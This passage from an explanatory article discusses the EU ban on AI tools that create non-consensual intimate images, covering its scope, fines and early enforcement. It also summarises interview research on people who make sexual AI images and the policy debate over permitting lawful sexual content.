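This ban separates lawful images from abusive ones much better than a rule about nudity could. But it doesn't cover edits that put a stranger in a swimsuit, which women complained about on X, or edits that remove a woman's hijab. Lawmakers needed some limit, since a ban on every humiliating edit would also cover satire, but they chose exposed body parts as the boundary, so the ban still relies partly on nudity.

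A company that sells a tool for making intimate images of identifiable people has to collect reliable evidence of their consent. Consent is difficult to check, for example when a user claims to have a partner's permission, so many companies may prefer to keep real people out of their products. The ban also allows authorized testing for CSAM where national law provides a defence, which addresses an obstacle that has kept researchers from testing safeguards directly.

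It is less clear how the rules apply to open-weight models. The Next Web argues that bans target finished apps but miss the underlying models, which stay available after the apps are gone. The EU rule may cover some of these models, because it mentions open-source releases when discussing what corrections a company can reasonably make. Much depends on what regulators count as "significant technical modification". If using someone's photographs to train an add-on counts, the original model's developer may not be responsible for the result.

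Violations can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, which is a weak deterrent for a profitable business.

Enforcement has barely begun. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge the law, though Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules.

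### People who make sexual images with AI

Rules that permit some sexual images assume that a sizeable group of people wants only those. Mink and colleagues provide the best evidence about this group. Between April and August 2025 they interviewed 28 people in 13 countries, 22 of whom mainly made pictures or other visual content. They recruited most participants from an online community, and approached only communities that banned sharing non-consensual images.

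Many interviewees wanted sexual pictures they couldn't find elsewhere. One artist said it could take months to find something that matched their tastes. Others cared more about the art. A disabled artist had relied on volunteers to carry out ideas about sexuality and disability, and could now work alone. An asexual interviewee enjoyed depicting the human form and found erotic art the most expressive kind.

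Some came for the technical challenge. They learned programming, tried to get hands and eyes right, or enjoyed the company of people who explained how the tools worked. A few made money, usually as a sideline. One received a commission from a pregnant sex worker who, he thought, wanted pictures of her body as it had been before the pregnancy.

Three of the 28 also disclosed that they had made NCII:

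- A professional tester of AI safeguards made sexual pictures of a politician and a celebrity. The tester said that posting such pictures would warn people about unsafe models, but the posts contained little more than a model's name.
- Another had grown bored with pornography and trained an add-on to reproduce a celebrity because nobody else had made one.
- The third trained an add-on for a paying client, who supplied a folder of photographs of a woman or man the interviewee didn't know. The interviewee never asked what the client did with it.

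None of the three described wanting to hurt anyone, and none acknowledged the harm to the person shown. A fourth interviewee defended a friend who made sexual pictures of people he knew, saying they looked like anime characters. Two others had refused paid requests for NCII, including one for pictures of a client's relative.

Three in 28 is not an estimate of how common this is, because the sample was small and people have good reasons to hide such behaviour. But the interviews undermine the idea that lawful creators and abusers form separate groups. Both kinds of user worked with some of the same techniques in the same communities, and their stated motives, such as curiosity and money, overlapped. To identify abuse, a company has to look at whose likeness a user wants, because it can't tell from the user's interests or technical skill.

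Even that would not have stopped two of the three, because they trained models themselves. Mink and colleagues recommend pressure on such people from their own communities. One moderator strengthened a community's rules against NCII after being interviewed, a small sign that this can work.

### The dispute over lawful sexual images

The practical case for banning all sexual output is that no service can reliably verify consent. A company that forbids sexual pictures doesn't have to decide whether a face belongs to a real person, and outsiders can easily test the rule. Users of a general-purpose service also lose fairly little, because they mostly use it for other things.

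Another, older argument for a ban is that pornography harms women whoever appears in it. Mink and colleagues trace this argument to the "porn wars" of the 1980s and 1990s, when anti-pornography feminists argued that pornography encourages discrimination and violence. The research reviews that Mink and colleagues cite have not established that it causes sexually violent beliefs or behaviour, and find that its effects vary between people. The difficulty of checking consent is a better reason for a ban.

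Defenders of lawful sexual expression point out that making a picture of an invented adult requires no performer who could be coerced. People can also explore private interests on their own computers without exposing themselves or a partner. This argument is strong for the picture itself but weaker for the model that made it. Developers trained many models on sexual pictures taken from the web without the consent of the people in them, and some training collections included pictures of abuse. Paying consenting performers for training pictures would answer that objection.

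Sex workers have interests both in permitting sexual image generation and in restricting it. Mink and colleagues interviewed two sex workers, one of whom had hoped to use the tools to avoid paying for a photographer, but both found that the tools couldn't reproduce their appearance consistently. The other described companies slipping clauses into performers' contracts to claim AI rights to their likenesses. A performer who signed might then have to compete for work with an AI-generated version of herself.

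Sex workers are targets of abuse too. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a British sex worker, Laura, who found a fabricated picture of herself kissing a celebrity. She was used to publishing sexual photographs, but the fake felt like a betrayal because she had not chosen it. A rule based on consent would have forbidden the fake, while a rule based on nudity would have forbidden her own photographs and might have allowed the fake, since a picture of a kiss need not show nudity.

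Queer artists object that companies' safety measures restrict how they can depict their own lives. One interviewee joined a group of gay men who experimented with the tools together because the tools worked well for straight men's tastes and badly for theirs. Officials have used vague obscenity rules against gay people before, so it is reasonable to fear that a broad ban will affect them more than others. Filters that block more than intended make the problem worse, but even a perfectly accurate filter would enforce the company's definition of "sexual".

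Victims' advocates emphasize that the harm can begin before anyone publishes an image. Kevin Butler, who led the University of Florida study, says an abuser can use a fake nude to stop a partner from leaving, reporting violence or seeking custody of children. But Mink and colleagues report that nearly half of Americans in an earlier survey believed that what people view privately doesn't affect others. That belief is easier to defend for images of invented people than for images of a classmate or former partner, who can't know whether the image will stay private.

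These positions conflict mainly over who should be exposed to harm from mistakes, and less over principle. Most defenders of sexual expression also oppose NCII, and a ban on NCII doesn't require a ban on erotic art. But any service that allows sexual pictures of real people will sometimes accept a false claim of consent. The person shown can't opt out of that risk, whereas an artist refused by one service can often use another. For tools that accept photographs, this favours a strict rule against sexual edits unless the person shown has confirmed consent. A tool that draws only invented adults from text carries much less of this risk, so the case for banning its output is weaker.
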